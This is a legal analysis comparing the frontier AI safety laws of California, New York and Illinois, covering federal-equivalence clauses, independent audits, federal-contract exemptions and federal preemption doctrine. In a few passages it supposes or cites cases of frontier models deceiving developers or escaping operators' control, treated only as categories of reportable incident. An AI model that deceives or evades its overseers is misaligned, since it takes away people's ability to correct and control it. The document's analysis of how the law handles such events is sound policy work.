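Lawyers have described the effect of Illinois's law in opposite ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it adds to a patchwork of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template used by California, New York and Illinois. Both are fair, since Illinois copied most of California's definitions and duties but added an audit. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers all three laws.

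The federal-equivalence clause follows the same pattern. It is in section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which calls it "interoperability."

| Question | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state have to designate a federal document? | No | No | Yes |
| How does it do so? | By regulation | By regulation | On the state agency's website |
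| What must the federal document provide on incident reporting? | Standards equivalent to the state's or stricter | Same | Same |
| What must its purpose be? | To address catastrophic risk | Same | To address it in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act |
| Must it require independent audits? | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Which state duties can it replace? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
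| Must the state receive copies of federal incident reports? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| Does breaking the federal rule violate state law? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happens if the federal document stops qualifying? | The state must revoke the designation | Same | The agency must update its guidance |

Illinois offers developers much broader relief than the other two states. A developer that complied with a qualifying federal rule would be treated as complying with the whole act, including its requirements for a published framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and an audit. But a federal rule must cover much more to qualify. A rule that dealt only with incident reports would qualify in California if its deadlines were short enough, but not in Illinois, because it would lack an audit requirement.

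None of the three federal candidates would qualify in Illinois. CIRCIA doesn't require an audit of how a company assesses catastrophic risk. The Center tests models, which is different from checking whether a company has kept its promises. The White House accord includes an outside auditor, but Illinois accepts only a document that "requires" audits, and the accord is voluntary.

The Illinois condition may be stricter than Illinois's own law. The federal audit must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. The state's audit covers compliance with section 10, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in section 15, so an Illinois auditor would examine it only indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

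The Illinois agency "shall" designate at least one federal document. Since it can't designate one that doesn't exist, the sensible reading is that it must act once a document qualifies. A developer would then have a better argument in Illinois than in the other two states if an official refused to recognize a suitable federal rule.

Illinois also left a gap in how a developer's protected status ends. In California and New York, the status lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the state revokes the designation. The Illinois clause mentions only the developer's withdrawal, so a company could claim that it was still protected after the agency had removed the federal document from its website. A court would probably find that the agency's update ended the protection.

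### What Illinois's auditors may see

A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

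The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For example, it can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no notes or copies. These examples all restrict how the auditor handles the material, so a developer that used a security rule to withhold a document entirely would probably breach the act.

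This provides a check on redaction that California and New York lack. Illinois's redaction clause is part of section 10, so the audit covers whether the developer's redactions were necessary and properly explained. In the earlier example of a model that outscored virologists, an auditor could read the 150 test questions and judge whether publishing them would have helped someone make a virus.

The auditor may not be qualified to make that judgment. The act requires auditors to have technical knowledge of AI safety, but not of biology or foreign weapons programs, and it doesn't require a security clearance. The auditor may therefore miss the same dangerous details as the developer, so the audit is better at catching excessive secrecy than dangerous disclosures.

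The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. The act also lets those officials see the report on request, but still with redactions. The developer keeps the unredacted version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

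Illinois officials therefore get a professional opinion on the secret material without receiving the material itself. This reduces the risk of a leak from a state office, but the officials must rely on an auditor the company chose and paid. Under California's November recommendations, auditors would instead hand over their unredacted findings.

Illinois's audits could also improve disclosure in California and New York. If a developer publishes one framework for all three states, the Illinois auditor will read the unredacted version of the document that residents of the other two states see. A developer that had redacted too much would have to justify the redactions to the auditor, and any correction would appear in the shared document. However, the auditor's confidentiality agreement could prevent it from telling the California or New York attorney general what it had found.

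## Exemptions for federal activity, federal contracts and preempted duties

A developer can use the federal-equivalence route only after a state office has approved a federal rule. Both laws also exempt risks arising from federal activity, with no approval needed. California's law does the same for duties that conflict with a federal contract and duties that federal law preempts.

New York has no counterpart to either of these. Section 1426 of the New York State Senate's bill lists its exceptions, which cover only academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities and Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. The rest of the bill does not mention federal contracts or preemption.

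California's two extra clauses are in section 5 of SB 53. The Legislature did not add that section to any of the state's codes, so someone who reads only the Business and Professions Code will not find the clauses. They have the same legal force as the rest of the act.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

Both statutes exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the military lawfully used a frontier model to disable an enemy's power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would not have had to assess that risk or summarize it for the public.

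The exclusion was a late concession. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, had no similar exclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, lists it among the changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected on national-security grounds. They worried that criminals or foreign adversaries would obtain the quarterly summaries at Cal OES, and they wanted the law not to require sensitive disclosures. The exclusion doesn't address this concern, because it narrows what a developer must assess without changing who holds the results.

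Lawyers' summaries mostly restate the exclusion. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and DLA Piper (2025) list it with the exclusions for publicly available information and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* does the same for the New York law. But some cases are difficult to decide from the exclusion's wording.

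The exclusion covers only the federal government's own activity. A company that trains a model for the Pentagon is carrying out its own activity, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover an accident at the company's data center. It also doesn't cover an allied government's use of the same model.

The activity must also be lawful. A state attorney general who wanted to bring a military operation within the definition would have to persuade a court that the operation was illegal. Few state judges would want to decide that, so this requirement will probably have little practical effect.

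The exemption applies only if the risk comes from the federal activity itself. If spies stole a model from a military server and used it to design a nerve agent, the risk would come from the spies, and the developer would still have to consider it. The answer is less clear if a model escapes its operators' control while the military is using it lawfully. The developer could argue that the risk came from a lawful operation. The state could reply that it came from the model's malfunction, since the definition of catastrophic risk separately mentions a model evading its user's control, and a federal agency can be a user.

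### Federal accidents that developers must still report

The exclusion applies only where a duty depends on catastrophic risk. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident include catastrophic risk in their definitions: harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other two are unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control. Their definitions require a death or bodily injury but don't refer to catastrophic risk, so a developer may have to report these incidents even if they happen during lawful federal activity.

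Suppose the Army is testing a supply truck driven by a frontier model at a base in California. The crew loses control, and the truck breaks a soldier's leg. Although the test is lawful and only one person is hurt, this looks like "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", which the developer would have to report to Cal OES. If the Army instead used the model to direct a strike that killed 60 enemy soldiers as intended, nobody would have lost control and the exclusion would apply, so the developer would have nothing to report.

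Neither statute defines loss of control, so the developer could argue that the truck had an ordinary software fault. The developer might also never learn of the accident, since the statutes require the developer, not the Army, to report it.

Neither state appears to regulate a federal agency that trains its own model. New York limits the word "person", and therefore "frontier developer", to individuals and nongovernmental organizations. California's SB 53 leaves "person" undefined, although the earlier SB 1047 had the same definition as New York's law. A California court would probably still exclude federal agencies, because a state generally can't regulate the federal government directly without Congress's consent.

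Federal laboratories run by private companies are a harder case. The federal government owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for example, but a limited liability company operates it. If that company trained a frontier model, it could count as a frontier developer even though all its work was for the government.

### Duties that conflict with a federal contract

Section 5(d) suspends SB 53 only to the extent that the act "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. The act doesn't define a strict conflict, but the natural reading is that the developer cannot obey both the contract and the act. On that reading, a contract with a tight delivery date wouldn't qualify just because writing a transparency report took up staff time.

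A general promise of confidentiality may not qualify either. Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, discusses this problem in agreements between developers and private partners. She notes that these agreements usually allow disclosures the law compels, but that some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary and probably fall outside that exception. She advises companies to write exceptions that specifically cover SB 53. A federal contract that allowed every disclosure required by law would not conflict with the act's mandatory duties, so an agency that wants to keep information from the state has to leave that exception out.

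Many Pentagon contracts contain a standard clause that forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract unless a contracting officer approves in writing. The clause would conflict with SB 53 if the officer refused to approve a disclosure that the law requires. If the developer never asked for approval, the state could argue that there was no strict conflict, because the developer might have been able to comply with both.

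The clause also depends on who signed the contract. If a developer supplies its model as a subcontractor to a defense company, the federal contract is with the defense company, so section 5(d), as worded, doesn't apply. A similar problem arises when a developer's subsidiary signs. In June 2025, for example, the Defense Department awarded a $200 million agreement for prototype AI systems to OpenAI Public Sector LLC. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as the person that trained the model, or began to, and it treats affiliates separately. A court would probably hesitate to make the exemption depend on which company in a group signed, but the text leaves room to argue that it does.

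The phrase "strictly conflict" comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). That bill's clause suspended only the main safety duties, and only for the products or services concerned. It also stated that those duties still applied to any use of a model that was not the subject of a federal contract, even if a federal agency had already used the same model. SB 53 omits that limit, and its clause applies to the whole act.

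The omission could matter a lot, because federal agencies buy many of the same models that the public uses. Suppose an agency bought chatbot subscriptions under a contract that forbade the developer from giving state officials any safety information about the model. SB 1047 would still have covered the public version, but under SB 53 the developer could argue that the contract overrides its duty to send Cal OES incident reports and internal-use summaries about that model, whoever was using it. A federal administration opposed to state AI laws could put such a term in every AI contract and free the largest developers from much of SB 53 without going to Congress.

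California could reasonably respond that the rule requiring courts to construe SB 53 liberally favors reading the exemption as covering only work done under the contract. But the text doesn't expressly impose that limit or require the contract term to protect national security. A federal agency can therefore meet the narrow "strictly conflicts" test fairly easily by writing a broad prohibition into the contract, if the developer agrees.

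### Duties that federal law preempts

Under Section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Constitution already makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law, so the clause does not change which duties apply.

The clause may still help California defend the rest of the act. If a federal statute prohibited companies from giving states the results of certain biological tests, a company might ask a court to strike down all of SB 53's reporting rules, arguing that they require what federal law forbids. California could reply that the rules, read with section 5(e), never required those results. Under that reading, the company could withhold them but would still have to report everything else.

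SB 53's severability clause has a similar effect. If a court finds a provision "or its application" invalid, the remaining provisions and applications stay in force. New York's severability clause preserves the rest of the RAISE Act if a court strikes down a section, a sentence or some other part, but it doesn't mention applications. A developer could therefore argue that if New York's incident-reporting duty is preempted for classified systems, a court must strike it down for every system. That argument would probably fail, since courts usually try to set aside no more of a statute than necessary, but California's clause rules it out more clearly.

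If Congress displaced all state regulation of frontier developers, neither clause would leave anything to save.

A developer that relies on section 5(d) or 5(e) doesn't have to tell the state, whereas one that uses the federal-equivalence route must declare its intent to Cal OES. A company could therefore decide on its own that a duty no longer applied, and the state might never find out. If the company was wrong, it could face a penalty even if it had acted in good faith.

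### A secret model for a defense agency

Suppose in 2027 a large developer trains a new general-purpose model for a defense agency, using more than 10^26 operations. The model's existence isn't classified, but the contract forbids the company to reveal it to anyone outside the project. The agency tests the model for two months and then begins using it on its own servers.

The model counts as a frontier model in both states because the definition depends on how a developer trains a model, not on who pays for it. The company must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Both statutes exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so the two months of testing don't count as deployment. The company deploys the model when the agency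 starts using it for its own work.

The company would have a weak argument that the agency, as the other party to the contract, is not a "third party". Both statutes also use "third parties" for the outsiders who help a developer assess its risks, and those outsiders normally have contracts with the developer.

The transparency report is due on or before the day the agency starts using the model. The federal-activity exclusion would let the company leave out the risks of the agency's lawful operations. But the report must still give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, because those requirements don't depend on catastrophic risk.

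Redaction can hide almost everything in the report, but not the report's existence. Even if the company blacked out every line and omitted the explanatory note, readers would see that it had deployed a model it would not name. Both statutes let a developer publish the report as part of a larger document, so the company might put the blacked-out pages in the system card for a public model. That would require a public release at the right time, and readers could still notice the pages. The company can't use the redaction clause to publish nothing, because the clause applies only when a developer "publishes documents".

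California's contract clause solves this problem. The company cannot both publish a report and keep the model's existence secret, so the duty to publish lapses. The company's other duties would depend on whether it could perform them without breaking the contract:

| Duty | California | New York, if the model runs partly there |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published framework when testing and securing the model | Still applies, because the company can do this in secret | Applies |
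| Publish a transparency report | Lapses | Applies unless federal law overrides it |
| Send an internal-use summary, if the company's own staff also use the model | Lapses for this model, but would apply if the contract barred only public disclosure | Applies unless federal law overrides it |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Lapses, but would apply if the contract barred only public disclosure | Applies unless federal law overrides it |
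| Give notice within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life | Still applies, because telling the defense agency would probably be enough | Applies, and telling the agency would probably be enough |

The contract would not excuse a lie. If the company told reporters that it had published a report on every frontier model it had deployed, it might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban would not strictly conflict with the contract, because the company could have kept the secret by declining to answer.

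Employees would lose some protection. SB 53 bars developers from making contracts that stop their safety staff from taking serious concerns to the attorney general. The defense contract would stop them, and it would prevail because section 5(d) covers the whole act. An engineer who thought the model was dangerously insecure would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which section 5(d) doesn't affect because that law isn't part of SB 53.

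New York's law would not apply if the company built the model in Texas and the agency ran it only in Virginia. If the agency also ran a copy at the Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, the company would owe the transparency report under New York's law and would have no federal contract exemption to rely on.

The company would have to argue that the Constitution allows a federal contract to override state law, which is harder to show than that a federal statute overrides it. If the model's existence were classified, federal secrecy law would prohibit the disclosure whatever the contract said. Otherwise the company could face a state penalty if it kept quiet, or a federal claim for breach of contract if it published. It would almost certainly keep quiet, and New York's attorney general would probably never find out.

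New York's disclosure statement could also reveal information about a defense contract. The statement doesn't have to list models, but a large developer must renew it whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". If a contract gave a defense agency ownership of the model, the company would have to renew its statement early, though the state's public list of filers doesn't have to include the reason. The agency could avoid this by keeping the model out of New York.

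## Whether federal power over national security displaces these laws

The reach of federal power depends on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause and how the Supreme Court has applied it, so neither state can settle the question by careful drafting.

The exclusive-competence objection is partly a legal claim that federal power over national security has already displaced state authority. No court is known to have ruled on that claim for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the best guide is older cases about immigration, sedition, foreign policy and nuclear power.

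### Express, conflict and field preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 displaced state laws relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services". In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that these words stopped state attorneys general from using ordinary consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. A broadly worded clause can therefore displace state law even in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as deceptive advertising.

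Conflict preemption can apply even if Congress never said it was displacing state law. It applies when a company can't obey both governments, or when the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a 1987 Honda sued because the car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while the technology matured. Honda could have obeyed both governments by installing airbags, but the Court held that state liability for choosing another restraint would have defeated the federal plan.

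Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room. It is the most drastic kind of preemption, because a state law can be displaced even if it agrees with federal law in every detail. The classic case is *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Pennsylvania required foreign nationals to register every year, pay a dollar and carry a card. Congress then passed a law that required them to register only once and did not require them to carry a card. The Supreme Court struck down the Pennsylvania law, holding that once Congress has enacted a complete scheme, a state may not "curtail or complement" it.

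### The case for displacement

The best argument against the two frontier laws starts with *Hines* and its modern successor, *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Arizona had made it a state crime to break the federal alien-registration rules. The state argued that its law shared the federal aim and adopted the federal standards, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck the provision down because Congress had occupied the field, where "even complementary state regulation is impermissible." The Court also objected that Arizona could have prosecuted people whom federal officials had decided not to prosecute.

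*Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956) applies the same reasoning to national security. Pennsylvania had convicted a Communist Party organizer of sedition against the United States. The Court held that three federal statutes against subversion left no room for the state's law, partly because the federal interest was dominant and state prosecutions might interfere with federal ones. A challenger to SB 53 could argue that a state collecting reports about AI-assisted weapons is in the same position as a state prosecuting sedition against the United States.

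The foreign-affairs cases go further, because some of them involved no federal statute. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), East German heirs challenged an Oregon law that let people in other countries inherit from Oregonians only if their governments met certain conditions. The Justice Department told the Court that applying the law in this case did not unduly interfere with American diplomacy, but the Court struck it down because Oregon's judges had been passing judgment on communist governments. Of the Court's decisions, *Zschernig* comes closest to holding that a state can lose its power to regulate because of the subject alone.

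*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is probably the most useful precedent for a challenger, since it concerned a California disclosure law. The law required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Clinton had made agreements with Germany and other countries that favored voluntary settlement through an international commission. Congress had not approved the agreements, and they did not mention state disclosure laws. The Court still struck down California's law, by five votes to four, because it put pressure on insurers when the president had chosen to seek their cooperation.

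A similar argument could be made about AI. The federal government tests frontier models through voluntary agreements and keeps the results private, while California and New York require disclosure under threat of fines. If the president agreed with other governments to share information about AI incidents in confidence, a challenger to the state laws would cite *Garamendi*.

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. Three months after the state passed it, Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The Court held unanimously that the state law undermined the president's discretion and bargaining power, even though both governments wanted Burma to change.

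The last element is the war power. In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), a state trooper and Army reservist who came home from Iraq with damaged lungs sued Texas under a federal law that protects veterans' jobs. States usually can't be sued for damages without their consent, but the Court held that by joining the Union they gave up that immunity when Congress uses its power to raise and support the armed forces. A challenger would argue that if states gave up even their immunity from lawsuits in this area, they probably did not keep a power to regulate weapons of mass destruction.

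These cases show that the Court reads state power over national security and foreign relations narrowly and sometimes disregards a state's good intentions. If Frazier is right that states cannot act on these subjects even when the federal government has not, the lack of a federal frontier AI law doesn't matter.

### What the argument lacks

Most of these cases depended on something Congress had done. *Hines*, *Arizona*, *Nelson*, *Crosby* and *Torres* all involved a federal statute on the same subject as the state law. In *Nelson* the Court added that its decision did not affect state sedition laws at times when the federal government had not occupied the field, and that states could always protect themselves against sabotage and violence.

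There is no comparable statute for frontier AI. As of 2 December 2026, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state laws over the previous year were an executive order, a set of White House recommendations and an agency's proposed policy statement, none of which is a statute.

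Existing federal laws in related areas cover different subjects from the state laws. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. In June the Commerce Department used them to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that the powers behind that order were never designed for frontier AI and may be open to legal challenge. The order shows that the federal government can already act against a particular model, but doesn't regulate how companies publish safety frameworks. CIRCIA, the federal cyber-reporting law, limits how states may use reports made to the federal government, which makes sense only if Congress expected states to keep regulating the same companies.

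The war power doesn't displace these laws by itself. In *Gilbert v. Minnesota* (1920), a man convicted under a state law against discouraging enlistment argued that only Congress could legislate about the war. The Court rejected the argument and upheld the conviction. Its views on free speech would not survive today, but the Court has never overruled its federalism holding. *Torres* doesn't contradict that holding, since the veteran in that case sued under a federal statute. *Torres* would matter if Congress used its war powers to give developers a right against the states and California resisted.

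*Zschernig* is the only case in which the Supreme Court has struck down a state law because of the federal government's general power over foreign affairs, without a treaty, statute or presidential agreement. The test was whether the state law had more than an incidental effect abroad. Requiring developers to publish a safety framework in California has little such effect. A challenge under *Zschernig* would be stronger if a state attorney general sued a Chinese developer and asked a judge to decide whether Beijing controlled its safety testing, because the judge would be doing roughly what Oregon's judges did when they assessed foreign governments in *Zschernig*. That would be a reason to stop the lawsuit, but hardly a reason to strike down the whole act.

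*Garamendi* required a formal agreement with a foreign government, and the Court has since limited its reach. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply with an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. The Court held that he could not displace Texas law without authority from Congress or a suitable treaty. It described *Garamendi* and similar cases as a narrow line about settling claims with foreign countries. An order that sets domestic AI policy has a weaker basis than Bush's memorandum, which sought to carry out a treaty obligation.

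Federal inaction doesn't help a challenger either. A boat passenger's widower sued an engine maker because its propeller had no guard, and the company replied that the Coast Guard had studied guards and decided not to require them. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed because a federal decision not to regulate does not by itself bar states from doing so. That ruling conflicts with Frazier's principle that federal inaction does not give states permission to regulate. He relies mainly on the Federalist Papers and on cases about the equality of the states. Those support his separate complaint that California is governing people outside its borders, which belongs in a Commerce Clause challenge.

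### What states have always done

States have a general power to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare, and courts usually presume that Congress did not mean to override it unless that intent is clear. In a November 2025 letter opposing a proposal to add preemption to the annual defense bill, the California Attorney General's office described SB 53 in those terms, as a law that protects the state and its people from catastrophic harms caused by AI.

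States commonly use this power to require disclosures from companies, such as reports of chemical spills, data breaches and workplace deaths. They also punish crimes involving the weapons that SB 53 describes. California's Penal Code makes it a crime to make or possess a weapon of mass destruction, and New York has offenses involving chemical and biological weapons. These state laws operate alongside federal laws on the same subjects.

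The Supreme Court has protected the states' role in punishing local crimes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had smeared chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox, burning the rival's thumb. The Court refused to read the statute as covering a local assault, because states have traditionally punished such crimes. The statute would plainly apply to a mass poisoning, but *Bond* makes it hard to argue that a subject is exclusively federal just because it involves chemical weapons.

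A challenger's best reply is *United States v. Locke* (2000). After the Exxon Valdez spill, Washington State adopted safety rules for oil tankers, including a duty to report accidents to the state. The Court unanimously struck down several of them. It did not presume that the state's rules survived federal law, because the federal government had regulated shipping since the first Congress. It also held that Congress meant Coast Guard regulations to be the only source of a ship's duty to report those accidents. The Court struck down the reporting rule even though Washington was trying to protect its own coast.

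Under *Locke*, federal rules on AI incidents could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act if Congress told an agency to write those rules and did not mention the states. Until then, the case has little bearing on these laws, because Congress had told the Coast Guard to decide which accidents ships must report, and no federal agency has the same instruction for AI models.

Even a successful challenge to these laws would leave the states some power over AI companies. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair business practice laws, which apply to every kind of business. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that the company tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The attorney general could bring that kind of claim even without SB 53.

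### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear safety is the clearest example of federal control over a potentially catastrophic technology, and Congress established that control by statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies under federal licenses, and in 1959 Congress set out which parts of nuclear regulation the states could take over. In its history of such laws, the Carnegie Endowment finds that one of the main reasons Congress has preempted state laws on emerging technology is to draw on federal expertise, especially about national security. Congress would have had less need to preempt these laws by statute if national security automatically excluded the states, though it sometimes legislates just to avoid disputes.

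States kept considerable authority over nuclear power even though the federal government regulates its safety. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a federal agency approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Utilities challenged the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The Supreme Court agreed with them that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from a few powers it had handed to the states. But it accepted California's explanation that the ban had an economic purpose, because a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down. The ban survived because Congress had left states free to decide whether they needed a power plant and what it should cost.

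A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court allowed a jury to award $10 million in punitive damages under state law against a company whose plutonium had contaminated an employee. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), it unanimously let a nuclear worker sue under state law after she reported contamination and lost her job. The Court reasoned that the lawsuit didn't affect radiation safety decisions directly enough to fall inside the federal field. That reasoning suggests SB 53's whistleblower protections would be harder to displace than the rest of the act.

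*Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2019, is the most recent of the nuclear cases and the most favorable to the states. Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore, a subject of federal regulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that federal authority begins only after the uranium leaves the ground. The company also argued, borrowing a phrase from *Hines*, that the ban stood in the way of Congress's purposes. Gorsuch answered that "a sound preemption analysis cannot be as simplistic as that" and that a challenger must point to a constitutional text or a federal statute, not a general federal interest. Only two other justices joined his opinion, but three more agreed that the ban should stand.

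Measured against that standard, a challenger to SB 53 has a strong federal interest and no text to go with it.

### Why yielding answers one claim and not the other

The clauses on redaction, federal contracts and equivalent federal rules all reduce the chance of a conflict with federal law. Each is a good answer to the complaint that the state law frustrates a federal program or makes companies do what federal law forbids.

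The laws' deference provisions don't answer a claim that the subject is exclusively federal. In Arizona v. United States, the Supreme Court held that a state alien-registration law was preempted even though it adopted the federal standards, because Congress had occupied the field. A state that defers on every point is still regulating, and a clause in its own statute can't restore a power that the Constitution or Congress has taken away. If federal law did displace California's act, section 5(e) would only confirm that result.

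This has two exceptions. The first is the exclusion of lawful federal activity, which takes some conduct out of part of the law altogether. If a court decided that military use of AI was an exclusively federal field, both states could reply that their definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it, although some incidents in federal hands would still be reportable. The second is *Zschernig*, which depended on how much the state law disturbed foreign relations, so a law that lets companies withhold anything dangerous to national security is easier to defend than one that doesn't.

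| Claim against the state laws | What a challenger needs | Do the deference clauses help? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress expressly displaced them | Words in a federal statute | No |
| A company can't obey both governments | A binding federal rule that forbids what the state requires | Yes |
| They obstruct a federal program | A federal law or formal agreement whose purpose they frustrate | Yes, in most cases |
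| Congress has occupied the field | A thorough federal scheme on the same subject | No, except for federal activity that the definitions leave out |
| The Constitution alone excludes the states | A serious effect on foreign affairs, or a new doctrine | Somewhat on foreign affairs, not at all on a new doctrine |

The two claims against which the clauses offer the weakest defense also have the least support at present, but a single act of Congress could change that. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the leading candidate, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Its section 9(b) would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on transparency about risk, outside audits or incident reports. Those subjects make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the state laws' deference to federal rules would not save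 any provision that section 9(b) covered. There might be a long dispute over whether "new" exempts duties already in force.

The bill may change, because one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed that state laws more protective than the federal one should survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Under her version, a state would have to show that its law was stricter than the federal one to keep it, so a clause that let companies follow a looser federal rule could count against the state.

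### Whether the state laws say too much

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both mention weapons of mass destruction and "national security." A more cautious drafter might have referred only to "severe harm to residents" and left the rest to the courts. A challenger might be able to quote the more explicit wording to argue that federal power over national security displaces these laws.

SB 53's connection to national security probably makes little difference to preemption for now. In *Hines* and *Arizona*, the Court defined the preempted field by the conduct being regulated, the registration of foreign nationals, rather than by the interest at stake. The Court also struck down Arizona's ban on unauthorized immigrants seeking work, but because it was an obstacle to a particular federal employment statute. By that method, the question for SB 53 is whether Congress has regulated the publication of AI safety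 documents and the reporting of AI incidents. The mention of biological weapons in the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't change the answer.

Both laws mention national security mostly to make allowances for it. They let companies withhold some information on that ground and tell officials to consider it before sharing or reporting information. A challenger would do better to quote Governor Newsom's signing message, in which he counted national security among the benefits of California's law, than anything in the operative text.

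The wording would matter much more if Congress occupied the field of frontier AI safety as it did nuclear safety. California saved its nuclear ban by showing that the ban had an economic purpose. According to Route Fifty's *State's Ban on Uranium Mining Upheld by U.S. Supreme Court* (2019), the uranium company relied on that history to argue that Virginia's safety motives should invalidate its ban on uranium mining. California could not defend SB 53 on economic grounds, because the law's purpose is safety, as its definitions show.

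It is uncertain how closely a future court would look at purpose. SCOTUSblog reported that Gorsuch thought judges should avoid searching for state legislators' hidden motives, while the three dissenters, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have used evidence of those motives to strike down Virginia's ban. The other three justices who voted for Virginia declined to go as far as Gorsuch. But the motive was in dispute in Virginia's case, and a court would not have to search for the motive behind California's and New York's laws.

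Vaguer language, such as "severe harm," would not have protected the laws much from a preemption challenge either, because a court could still infer their purpose from the 50-death threshold and the legislative history. It would also have left developers unsure what to assess, and that drawback outweighs a small advantage in a lawsuit that may never come.

### State penalties for breaking a federal rule

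One clause, the federal-equivalence route, does resemble what Arizona did. It treats a breach of a designated federal rule as a violation of state law, and so attaches a state penalty to a federal standard.

Suppose a federal agency requires AI companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and California designates that rule. A large developer declares that it will follow the federal rule. The developer has an incident on 1 March and reports it to the agency on 7 March. The agency accepts the explanation for the delay and takes no action. California's attorney general then sues for a penalty of up to $1 million. A report on 7 March would have met California's own 15-day deadline, so the only thing the company did wrong was miss a federal deadline that the federal government chose not to enforce.

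The company would cite *Arizona*, where the Court objected to this kind of second enforcer. Congressional Research Service's *Arizona v. United States* (2012), a report written for Congress, concluded that mirroring federal law in state criminal penalties "does not suffice to avoid preemption" in immigration. The company would also cite *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which patients claimed under state law that a consultant had lied to the Food and Drug Administration to get a medical device approved. The Court threw out the claim because the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is federal in character, and because the agency needs to decide for itself how to respond when someone misleads it. A late report to a federal agency seems to be part of the same relationship.

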